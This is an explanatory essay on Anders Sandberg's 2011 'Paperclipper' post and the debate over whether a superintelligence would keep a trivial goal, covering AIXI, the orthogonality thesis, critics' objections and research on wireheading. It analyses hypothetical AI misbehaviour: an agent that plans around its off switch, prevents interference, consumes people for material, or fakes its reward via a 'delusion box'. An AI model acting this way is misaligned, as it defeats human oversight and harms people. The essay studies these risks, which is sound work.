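# Anders Sandberg's "Why we should fear the Paperclipper" on a superintelligence with a silly goal

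## The paperclip example and the terms of the argument

*Why we should fear the Paperclipper* is a blog post published on 14 February 2011 by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote it because the topic kept coming up in his discussions and he wanted "a writeup once and for all". The post tells a short story about an artificial intelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which ends up turning the Earth, and later the universe, into them. It then replies to eight objections.

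Some of those objections share the idea that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely notice that a world full of paperclips is worthless, and would then want something better. We can call this the silly-goal objection, though Sandberg never uses the word "silly" in the post. He answers that the machine would understand all this and carry on anyway. He does not mention the orthogonality thesis, the name people now usually use when discussing the question.

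Sandberg does not say who kept raising the topic, but it was probably people around the FHI. The institute had held a conference on machine intelligence a month before the post, and *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll of 35 attendees. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Many assigned substantial probability to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences.

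### Where the paperclips came from

Sandberg did not invent the example, and he credits nobody for it. The usual reference is *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the FHI. Bostrom uses paperclips twice in that paper, first to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He says a superintelligence might have "something completely arbitrary" as its sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and might resist any attempt to change that goal. He later describes an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine starts converting first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

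The other person who has claimed the example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who was active on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. When the podcaster Sam Harris asked him whether the example was Bostrom's, Yudkowsky replied "As far as I know, it's me", and a moment later added "It could still be Bostrom". The exchange is in MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018).

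The dates slightly favor Yudkowsky as the originator of the example, without settling the question. He mentioned a machine intelligence devoted to manufacturing paperclips in a message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, and Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer. But people write conference papers months before they present them, and the two men knew each other's work. According to its edit history, LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer* first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two, and then Yudkowsky alone.

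Yudkowsky's account of what prompted the example is more useful than the question of priority. As he told Harris in the MIRI transcript, somebody had asked what right humans have to constrain things smarter than themselves, since whatever such things create is bound to be very worthwhile. He had a good deal of sympathy for the sentiment but thought it factually wrong about what a random AI would do once someone made it much bigger. So on his telling the paperclips began as a reply to a close relative of the silly-goal objection. (He has also said that most people take the wrong lesson from them.)

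This explains why the goal had to be so trivial. If the imagined machine's goal were to cure cancer or win a war, readers would argue about cancer and war. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a later version of the same wiki entry, says paperclips were chosen because the goal carries little emotional weight, seems to pose little danger, and is one that hardly anyone would ever build a machine to pursue. Yudkowsky adds that paperclips stand for something worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". It is hard to believe that making paperclips has some value humans are too limited to see, though a generous reader might suppose this of a superintelligence's other strange projects, and might be right about many of them.

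A paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* entry defines the goal more exactly, making the value of an outcome proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by how many seconds each one lasts. Sandberg's version counts the clips manufactured. This difference doesn't affect the dispute over silly goals, though it would matter to an engineer, because a machine that counts clips made has no reason to preserve them.

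### Goals, utilities and rewards

If a man wants fitness for its own sake, rather than to please his doctor or live longer, fitness is his *final goal*. Buying running shoes and getting up at six are means to it, and he would drop either one if it stopped helping.

A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. For example, it could assign a number to every way a man's year might go, with a higher number the fitter he is at the end. An agent with a utility function tries to make the number as large as it can. The number depends on the outcome itself, in this case the state of the man's heart and legs.

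He also wears a step counter. The number on its display is a *reward signal*, an input he receives that usually goes up when he does what makes him fitter. But if he straps the counter to his dog and stays on the sofa, the number will go up while he gets no fitter. Researchers call this *wireheading*, which means raising one's own reward signal directly instead of bringing about what it was meant to measure. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) retells the standard illustration, which comes from experiments in the 1950s. Rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry of their own brains pressed it repeatedly and ignored food.

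### AIXI

Sandberg builds his Paperclipper on "an architecture similar to" AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare AIXI to a chess computer that, with enough computing power, could play perfectly by working through the consequences of every possible combination of moves. AIXI works through every course of action open to it, under every hypothesis about the universe that a computer program could express. It initially treats simpler hypotheses as more likely, revises the probabilities as observations come in, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

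Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits a slightly simplified version into one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent's lifetime consists of cycles numbered 1 to *m*. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a<sub>k</sub>*, and its environment returns an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward *r<sub>k</sub>*. Rewards can be very sparse. In chess, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time.

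The square bracket holds what the agent is after: the sum of all its rewards from now to the end of its life.

The part of the formula to the right of the bracket represents AIXI's model of the world. Each *q* is a computer program that serves as a guess about how the environment works. Given a series of actions, it outputs the observations and rewards that would follow. *U* is the universal computer that runs these programs, *a*<sub>1:*m*</sub> is the whole series of actions, and *e*<sub>1:*m*</sub> is the whole series of resulting observations and rewards. The condition under the sum sign admits only programs whose output matches the history in question, which permanently excludes any program that gets the past wrong. According to Hutter, AIXI learns by eliminating programs this way.

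Each surviving program gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Every additional bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This weighting formalizes Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

The rest of the formula is an alternating chain of "max" and "Σ". Each "max" stands for the agent choosing its best action, and each "Σ" stands for an average over what the environment might do next. They alternate because the agent acts, sees what happens, and uses what it saw to choose its next action. The "arg max" at the front picks out the action that comes out best over the whole calculation, and AIXI takes that action.

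For example, suppose AIXI has one last button to press, either left or right, and only two programs remain. The first is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8, and it gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and nothing for pressing right. The second is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32, and it gives nothing for pressing left and 3 for pressing right. Pressing left scores 1/8 × 1, or 0.125, and pressing right scores 1/32 × 3, or about 0.094, so AIXI presses left. If the second program's reward were 5 instead of 3, pressing right would score about 0.156. AIXI would then press right, because the larger reward would outweigh the second program's lower probability.

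AIXI's formula does not specify what the rewards are for. Whoever sets up the agent can attach them to chess wins or to paperclips without changing how it predicts and plans. That makes AIXI a convenient model for Sandberg, who needs an agent with unlimited intelligence and a goal he can choose.

In Hutter's formula, the reward is an input, like the figure on the step counter. Sandberg writes of an AI that maximizes "the reward given by a utility function", which blurs the difference between reward and utility, and in parts of the post he treats the machine as maximizing the actual number of clips. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention more general variants of AIXI that maximize a utility function over their observations and actions, so Sandberg could have meant more than one kind of machine. Whether the Paperclipper would settle for faking its own count depends on which kind it is.

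No computer can run AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called this the model's "major drawback". AIXI's sum ranges over all programs, and no general method can determine which of them will finish running. Yudkowsky (2015) notes that the agent would need a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that identifies which ones will. Hutter later described AIXI more precisely as "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, though in general nobody could tell when it had settled. Cut-down versions can run, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

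Sandberg concedes in the post that AIXI is uncomputable, but this does little harm to his argument. The silly-goal objection is about what a superintelligence would want, however it was built, and a fully specified ideal is more useful for that question than a vague description of something buildable. Muehlhauser and Hibbard similarly defend the use of AIXI because, although some experts doubt that approximating it will ever lead to human-level AI, it was the first model of general intelligence exact enough to support formal arguments about how such agents would behave. The theory behind AIXI is still in use. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take "Universal AI" as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

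### The orthogonality thesis

The general claim that people now attach to the paperclip example comes from Bostrom (2012). *The Superintelligent Will* argues that an agent with "more or less any" final goal could "in principle" be as intelligent or as unintelligent as you like, with few exceptions. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes, or lines at right angles, so an agent's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other.

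The hedge "more or less" covers a few odd exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory to hold a very complex goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means that the combinations are logically possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. The thesis is also not a forecast of which goals real systems will have. He thinks an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to create than one with humanlike values, but someone could accept either that claim or the thesis without the other.

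The strength of the silly-goal objection depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. In this paper Bostrom means something close to instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His 2003 paper had defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". The objection sounds much more plausible under the older definition, because it is odd to call something supremely wise if it thinks paperclips are the point of existence, and less odd to call it supremely good at planning.

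The thesis also claims much more than Sandberg needs. He describes one kind of machine with one goal. If his description is correct, it is an example of the thesis, but it does not show that every goal would fit equally well in every kind of mind.

Bostrom's paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in May 2012, fifteen months after the post, and its bibliography includes a manuscript from May 2011, so the final text is certainly later than the post. It is less clear whether a draft or a talk was already circulating in February 2011. Some citations of the thesis carry the year 2011, which suggests that a version circulated before publication, but they don't give a month. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both spoke at the FHI's conference that January. According to a conference report that a commenter quotes in the LessWrong thread *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence conference*, they discussed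 the foresight needed to reach safe and beneficial AI. The report doesn't mention orthogonality, but Bostrom may well have presented the idea there. He and Sandberg worked at the same institute, and Bostrom thanks Sandberg in the paper for comments and discussion, so the two texts probably grew out of the same conversations.

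## The case that a superintelligence would give up a silly goal

People give at least three reasons for expecting a superintelligence to drop a goal like making paperclips, often without distinguishing them. One is that the machine would understand that nobody wanted this. Another is that it would discover by reasoning that other things are worth more. Some people also say that a machine unable to question its own goals wouldn't be intelligent. Most careful versions of these arguments appeared after Sandberg's post, so he was probably answering less careful ones.

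*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes inferring that a superintelligence probably would have hostile goals from the claim that it could. Objectors can make the reverse mistake if they argue that paperclip maximizers would be rare and conclude that nobody could build one.

### The machine would understand what its makers wanted

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) gives the fullest statement of this view. The nanny is an AI that is told to maximize human happiness and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore points out that if a person proposed this, most of us would question that person's sanity, yet writers on AI risk call the machine superintelligent. He quotes a similar complaint Bill Hibbard made in 2006 about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to value smiles and covers the galaxy with tiny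 smiley faces. Hibbard objected that such an AI would have to be clever enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Loosemore himself argues that the machine in the nanny story would be inconsistent. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts have vague edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. For the nanny story to happen, the machine would have to reply "I don't care" when its programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility": once the system reaches a conclusion, it never considers that its reasoning may have led it astray. The machine would have to act as if it were infallible while knowing that it isn't, and he doesn't believe that a coherent mind could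 tolerate this.

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, Loosemore asks why, if the machine ignores overwhelming evidence about the dopamine plan, we should suppose that it never did so before. He argues that a machine that had ignored inconvenient facts throughout its development would never have become superintelligent. He adds that none of this depends on human morality.

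He blames the problem on one kind of design, which stores knowledge as explicit statements and picks whatever action has the highest expected utility. He prefers a design he calls "swarm relaxation", in which a large number of weak constraints adjust to one another, so that no single badly worded goal can control what the system does. He said in 2014 that no general intelligence of the first kind existed, and that the roughly seven billion people alive were all of the second kind. He predicts that a machine of the first kind would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as the second.

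But being wrong about the world is different from having a goal that someone else considers a mistake. A comment in the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* argues that an AI could be humble about all its beliefs and still have no way of concluding that its goal was mistaken. If a paperclip maximizer overestimates the strength of a type of steel, it will make fewer clips, so it has a reason to correct the error. If it learns that its programmer only wanted a few boxes of clips, it has learned something true about the programmer, but it loses no clips by carrying on. It could therefore ignore the programmer's wishes without being careless about evidence in general, which answers Loosemore's question about how such a machine could have become superintelligent.

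Loosemore's argument has to assume that the machine treats its goal as an attempt to write down what its makers wanted, and cares whether the attempt succeeded. Sandberg's Paperclipper doesn't, but engineers might build a machine that does. Loosemore suggests adding code that checks each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky had worried that such a machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve, and Loosemore replies that it would have to ask before doing that too. This is a fair reply and a reason to expect good designs to be safe, but it gives us no reason to expect bad designs to repair themselves.

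Loosemore partly concedes this in the comments under the longer essay, where he sets aside cases where the builder never tries to give the machine empathy, since any fool can design failure into a system. This excludes anyone who simply builds a machine to make paperclips. Yet both versions of the essay conclude that even the worst-designed logical AI would never turn dangerous. His argument supports only the weaker claim that careful designers are unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

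A commenter on *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a LessWrong summary of a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, applied the same idea to paperclips. In the commenter's scenario, a self-improving AI is somewhat confused about what its creator meant by giving paperclips infinite value. It might reason that the creator wanted to make money, then ask why, and end up following the preferences of humanity as a whole. The commenter gave this a low probability and limited it to machines that are good at philosophical reflection. The scenario also requires the AI to be confused at the start, which it would not be if its utility function already gave every outcome a definite number.

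### Reason would show the machine what is worth doing

Chalmers's paper connects the question to an old dispute. On David Hume's view, values are independent of rationality, so a system could want anything, however intelligent and rational it was. On Immanuel Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, then machines that keep designing smarter machines should also produce more moral ones, which Chalmers calls a "morality explosion".

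He presents this as a possibility without endorsing it. A machine might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have had in mind a special sort of rationality that includes morality, which a very clever machine could lack. Even if intelligence does affect values, it might not push them toward morality. Chalmers leans toward Hume but says he can't be certain. He also notes that, on the Kantian view, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject whatever values we had given it, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to control AI.

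This route rules out the Paperclipper only if there are facts about what is worth doing, greater intelligence leads a machine to discover them, and discovering them changes what it wants. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post defending this sort of argument, accepts that the argument depends on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and gives moral realism a probability of about 85%. But this figure covers only the first requirement. One moral realist in the LessWrong thread *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* grants that a superintelligence could probably work out that making paperclips is wrong, but asks how this would change its behavior.

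A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible if all three requirements hold for every possible rational agent, but only unlikely if they describe a tendency.

Giving up paperclips wouldn't necessarily make the machine safe for us. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog describes a scenario in which superintelligences discover a cosmic purpose and freely abandon their old aims for it. The post calls it tempting to think that they would then be friendly to us. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

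Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to get to ethics without assuming that Kant was right. Simply being coherent isn't enough, he thinks, because a Caligula who wanted to maximize suffering could be perfectly coherent. He starts instead from claims that he finds in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and applies them to a paperclip maximizer:

1. Programmers can't fully spell out a goal of any real complexity in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves too much open. Do staples count? What about clips 20 nanometers long, or clips that nobody could ever use because all the paper and people have become clips?
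2. The machine therefore has to learn what its final goal is.
3. It can do so by looking for coherence among its beliefs and its possible goals. This is Petersen's way around a puzzle he takes from Hume. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to reveal a deeper goal that was the real one all along, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the change but too formal to count as a goal itself.
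4. Coherence has to extend over time. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anesthetic. But she knows that she will be horrified when the day comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the appointment.
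5. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendants. What connects them is the goal they share.
6. The connection also runs backward, to the people who designed the machine. It should therefore treat their aims as relevant to its own, work out why people want paperclips, and make useful ones.
7. The designers' aims are connected in the same way to other people's. Even if the designer is a mad scientist taking revenge on an office supply store boss, the machine will find no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. It will try to reconcile them all, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

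On Petersen's account, the machine finds out that its goal was to make useful paperclips for people; it doesn't decide that paperclips are worthless. His view is therefore close to Loosemore's.

Petersen says that he added the backward step to the designers himself, and it looks like the weakest step in the argument. A machine has a practical reason to make its plans fit with those of its successors, because the successors will have to carry out its plans. Once it exists, it doesn't depend on its designers in this way. It could study their aims closely without adopting them.

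He also concedes that the argument might not apply to a simple goal. If a programmer could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble". He suspects that a goal this simple might not be able to support a real mind, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because many plausible claims would all have to be true. For comparison, seven independent claims that are each 85% likely have about a 32% chance of all being true. His argument is therefore about likelihood, and by his own estimate its conclusion is probably false.

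### A mind that cannot question its goals

The philosophers Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both, but they think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. To escape our control, a machine would need general intelligence, meaning more of the kind humans have. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

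On this view, instrumental intelligence alone would not make a machine dangerous. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take into account that power supplies and human opponents also affect whether it wins. Müller and Cannon call this moving between "frames", or ideas of what is relevant to a problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can do what the general does would stop before considering whether its goal is worth pursuing.

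Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. On the usual argument, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Yet it supposedly can't think that it should avoid stabbing its opponent because that would hurt her, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

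The line between permitted and forbidden thoughts seems less arbitrary given that all the permitted thoughts are about how to win. The general doesn't cross that line either, since she gives up a battle to win the war and never asks whether the war is worth winning. The proponents' better evidence is that people sometimes revise their deepest goals. But the proponents say this often happens when goals conflict, and a paperclip maximizer has only one final goal.

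*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* also moves rather quickly from being able to think about a goal to being willing to change it. As a commenter pointed out in reply, the orthogonality thesis lets an agent consider any proposition, and only denies that the proposition must move the agent. The authors answered elsewhere in the thread that they assume the results of reflecting on goals are "not random", which brings them close to Kant's position again. They do discuss two replies open to their opponents, that no goal is better than any other, or that a machine could see what is right and feel no motivation to do it. They reasonably ask anyone relying on either reply to say so and defend it.

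Another commenter offered AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, as a counterexample, because it would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about goals at all. That may be true, but it makes the disagreement largely about what to call "generally intelligent", since such a machine would outplan us whether or not we used the term for it.

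Müller and Cannon grant that a superintelligent agent with only instrumental intelligence is possible, so they don't deny that someone could build a paperclip maximizer. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument that AI is an existential risk, but add that they could well be wrong. They also accept that purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

In *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) asks which goals very smart minds in the actual universe would tend to have. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who works on OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general intelligence. He allows that the orthogonality thesis might be true "in principle", but he says that your head could also, in principle, spontaneously reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that.

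Goertzel's answer draws on the idea of "open-ended intelligence", which David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas had proposed the same year. On this view, an intelligent system invents, revises and abandons goals as it develops, rather than maximizing one fixed thing, much as a growing child becomes interested in new things. The goals that programmers start with may only support its early development. Goertzel thinks that a machine locked onto its original goal wouldn't develop in this sense, so he finds it very unlikely that a superintelligence would pursue "such an extremely stupid goal" as paperclips. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, he had made the same case about a machine built to calculate pi, which he expected to end up with a "less idiotic goal".

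Goertzel also suggests that in a struggle between powerful AIs, those free to create successors with different goals would beat those that insisted on keeping the same utility function. This would put paperclip maximizers at a disadvantage, and the argument doesn't appeal to morality, but he doubts that there will be a simple struggle of this kind. The rest of his case depends on whether intelligence really grows in a way that keeps changing a system's goals, and he acknowledges that he is offering intuition on this point, not proof.

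Even if Goertzel is right, a machine that gives up making paperclips may not adopt a better goal. He agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AI which starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones. A machine built to protect people could lose that goal just as the Paperclipper could lose its goal of making paperclips.

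## Sandberg's answer that the machine would understand and carry on

In Sandberg's story, a programmer builds an AI along the lines of AIXI and connects it to a 3D printer as a test. He sets its utility function to reward it in proportion to the number of paperclips manufactured. At first nothing seems to happen while the AI runs through possibilities. It notices that smarter systems generally make more paperclips, so it makes itself smarter. It estimates how many clips the printer could produce, and sees that more raw material would mean more clips. It then devises and successfully carries out a plan to manufacture devices that will make it much smarter still, prevent interference, and turn the Earth and later the universe into paperclips.

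The machine never malfunctions in this story, and its final goal never changes. It seeks intelligence, raw material and protection from interference only because they help it make more clips.

### What the machine would know

Sandberg answers the objection that the AI would realize the programmer didn't mean this. An AIXI-like machine, he writes, "will certainly realize this, and it will not change course". One of the programs it simulates will eventually work out that the programmer doesn't want to become paperclips, but his annoyance is irrelevant because sparing him would mean fewer clips. If a clip weighs a gram and the machine can make clips out of any matter, a 70-kilogram programmer is worth 70,000 clips, and the utility function includes no penalty for using him.

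Knowing what the programmer wants would still be useful to the machine. It could predict that he will reach for the off switch, and plan around that. So a better understanding of people would make this machine more dangerous to them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the AI would have to be too stupid to understand its instructions, but it doesn't apply to a machine that treats its instructions as evidence of what its makers want, which is the kind Loosemore recommends.

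Sandberg then concedes much more to his critics by imagining a world where something like Kantian ethics is true, so that sufficiently smart minds considering what they ought to do always converge on one correct moral system. The machine's sub-programs would then realize that turning everyone into paperclips might be deeply immoral. But he says the machine would still behave the same way, because its initial utility function determines what it does.

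Sandberg's reply depends on how he thinks the machine chooses. He describes AIXI as simulating all possible programs and checking how many paperclips it would get by following each one's advice. A program that had discovered the moral truth would presumably advise leaving people alone, which would score badly, so the machine would follow some other program. Sandberg doesn't discuss what happens if every sufficiently smart program becomes moral and refuses to help. The machine might then have to rely on programs that are less smart, or that never consider what they ought to do. It could still be dangerous, but perhaps much less capable.

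Sandberg's description of AIXI is a little loose, and the standard version avoids this difficulty. In Hutter's formula, the programs model the environment rather than give advice, and the agent does the planning itself. A program that models a world full of wise people will predict what they would say about the paperclip plan and how they would try to stop it, but the program can't refuse to cooperate.

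Sandberg's wording better fits another of Hutter's designs, the time-limited agent in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). In that design, programs do propose actions, each with an estimate of the expected reward, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest estimate. It considers only programs that provably never overestimate their reward, so a moral program couldn't win by overstating how many paperclips it would produce. But the worry about refusals would apply to this agent.

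Some people object that an entity which can't change its goals isn't truly intelligent. Sandberg calls this a "No True Scotsman" fallacy, which means redefining a term to exclude a counterexample. He takes intelligence to mean being good at solving problems in a general, uncertain world, and his AI meets that definition. He suspects that people who ask for more really want an intelligence that is friendly, useful or creative in a way that suits humans. His charge is fair against someone who redefines intelligence after hearing about the Paperclipper, but less fair against Müller and Cannon, who ten years later gave separate reasons for thinking that general intelligence includes reflecting on goals.

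Sandberg concedes that the AI may not be a moral agent, whether or not it has experiences, because moral agents are supposed to be able to change their minds through reason and the Paperclipper's sense of right and wrong is hard-wired. This affects whether we could blame the machine, but doesn't make it less dangerous. It also weakens the reply about Kant, since Kantians could say that their theory covers only agents who can be moved by moral reasons, and that the Paperclipper isn't one.

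### Paperclips or the paperclip count

Sandberg also asks whether the AI would deceive itself by rewriting its software to believe it was making clips at a fantastic rate while it sat dreaming. He says it would decide against this because it decides using its current views, not the hacked ones, and on its current views dreaming produces very few clips.

He allows that the AI would change its utility function if it had good reason to expect more clips as a result. If God credibly offered to make an infinite number of clips on condition that it stopped turning the Earth into them, it would presumably stop at once. (Strictly speaking, this is only a change of plan. For a change of goal, God would have to insist that the machine come to prefer staples.)

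Commenters on LessWrong attacked this part of the post. They said that AIXI's goal depends on the string of bits it receives, not on paperclips, so a clever enough AIXI could disconnect the wire from the printer and attach a tiny device that always reports success. One commenter asked how anyone would give an AI a goal that depends on the actual number of clips, since Sandberg assumes throughout that it has one. Another thought that you would have to teach AIXI what a paperclip is in every mathematically possible world, or somehow single out ours, and that neither was feasible.

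The commenters were right about standard AIXI, whose reward is part of its input. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an AIXI-like agent access to a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets the agent alter its inputs before they reach it. They argued that a reward-seeking agent will program the box to deliver the maximum reward forever.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to there being a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it could earn honestly if there is one. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since the box pays 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most *P*r̄ + (1 − *P*), even if we assume that the agent would earn perfect rewards in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box by the time

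$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that could earn 0.5 honestly will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it could earn 0.9 honestly, it may hold out until it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become as sure as it needs to by exploring.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't necessarily help. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that scores 1 for reaching a goal, halved for each step of delay. If this agent judges success by its observations alone, it too will use the box. If it can fake the right observations in 3 steps but needs 10 to produce them by actually reaching the goal, faking has the higher expected score whenever the box has a probability above 1 in 128.

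To see how this affects Sandberg's argument, imagine that the Paperclipper has to choose between three options. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Clips made | Clip count received as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal and make clips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fake the count | 10 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Adopt a sensible goal | 10 | 10 |

Sandberg's reply is correct for a machine that values paperclips. Such a machine compares how many clips it predicts each option would produce, so it keeps its goal. But the reply is wrong for a machine that values the signal reporting the count, because that machine will fake the count, even though it too decides by its current views, as Sandberg says.

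Neither agent adopts the sensible goal. The LessWrong criticism weakens Sandberg's prediction that the machine would make clips, but it doesn't support the silly-goal objection. A machine that fakes its count never valued paperclips, so it hasn't discovered that they are worthless.

Faking the count wouldn't necessarily make the machine safe, either. One commenter asked whether it might still kill us all, to make room for larger numbers or to stop anyone from cutting off the supply. Another said it might, comparing the machine to heroin addicts, who sometimes commit crimes and are sometimes too drowsy to be dangerous. Ring and Orseau's paper gives some reason to worry. In a simplified case they consider, the world can rewrite the agent's code, but only by replacing it with the code of a "simpleton" agent that always does the same thing. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then has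 exactly the same best strategy as an agent whose sole task is to survive. They add that, unlike a human drug user, the agent can still reason and receive information about the world.

### Agents that score outcomes

Sandberg's answer requires a machine that scores outcomes, and researchers were starting to define such agents around the time he wrote. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function that the agent applies to its own predictions. The agent scores each possible future with its current function, and rewriting that function to give higher scores would not improve the future by that standard. But Dewey's function still takes observations as input, so the agent might raise its score by putting a video screen in front of its own camera.

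Dewey also described agents that start with a pool of possible utility functions and learn from experience how much weight to give each one. Such an agent could treat what people want as evidence about its own goal. The Paperclipper can't do this because its programmer has already fixed its goal.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses the problem of the camera. His agents infer a model of the environment from their actions and observations, then compute utility from that model. He uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would give him a false picture of how they are.

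In the second of his two worked examples, the agent observes a true-or-false switch through a sensor that it can override, and it scores a point whenever its last action matches the switch. The switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a random one. If the agent leaves the sensor alone, it can predict the switch on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875 points a step. If it always overrides the sensor, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

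Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. The incentive also depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable, because an agent that could predict everything would no longer need to look. His approach partly answers the commenter who wanted a definition of "paperclip" for every possible world. He drops the requirement that the definition work in every world. The designers instead supply a description, perhaps with pictures, and the agent matches it to something in the model it has learned. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

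Hibbard's reasoning in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), is very close to Sandberg's. Hibbard says he doesn't become a meth addict because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made this reasoning exact. They compared agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. With some notation removed, a "hedonistic" agent and a "realistic" agent value an action *a<sub>t</sub>* as follows:

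$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]$$

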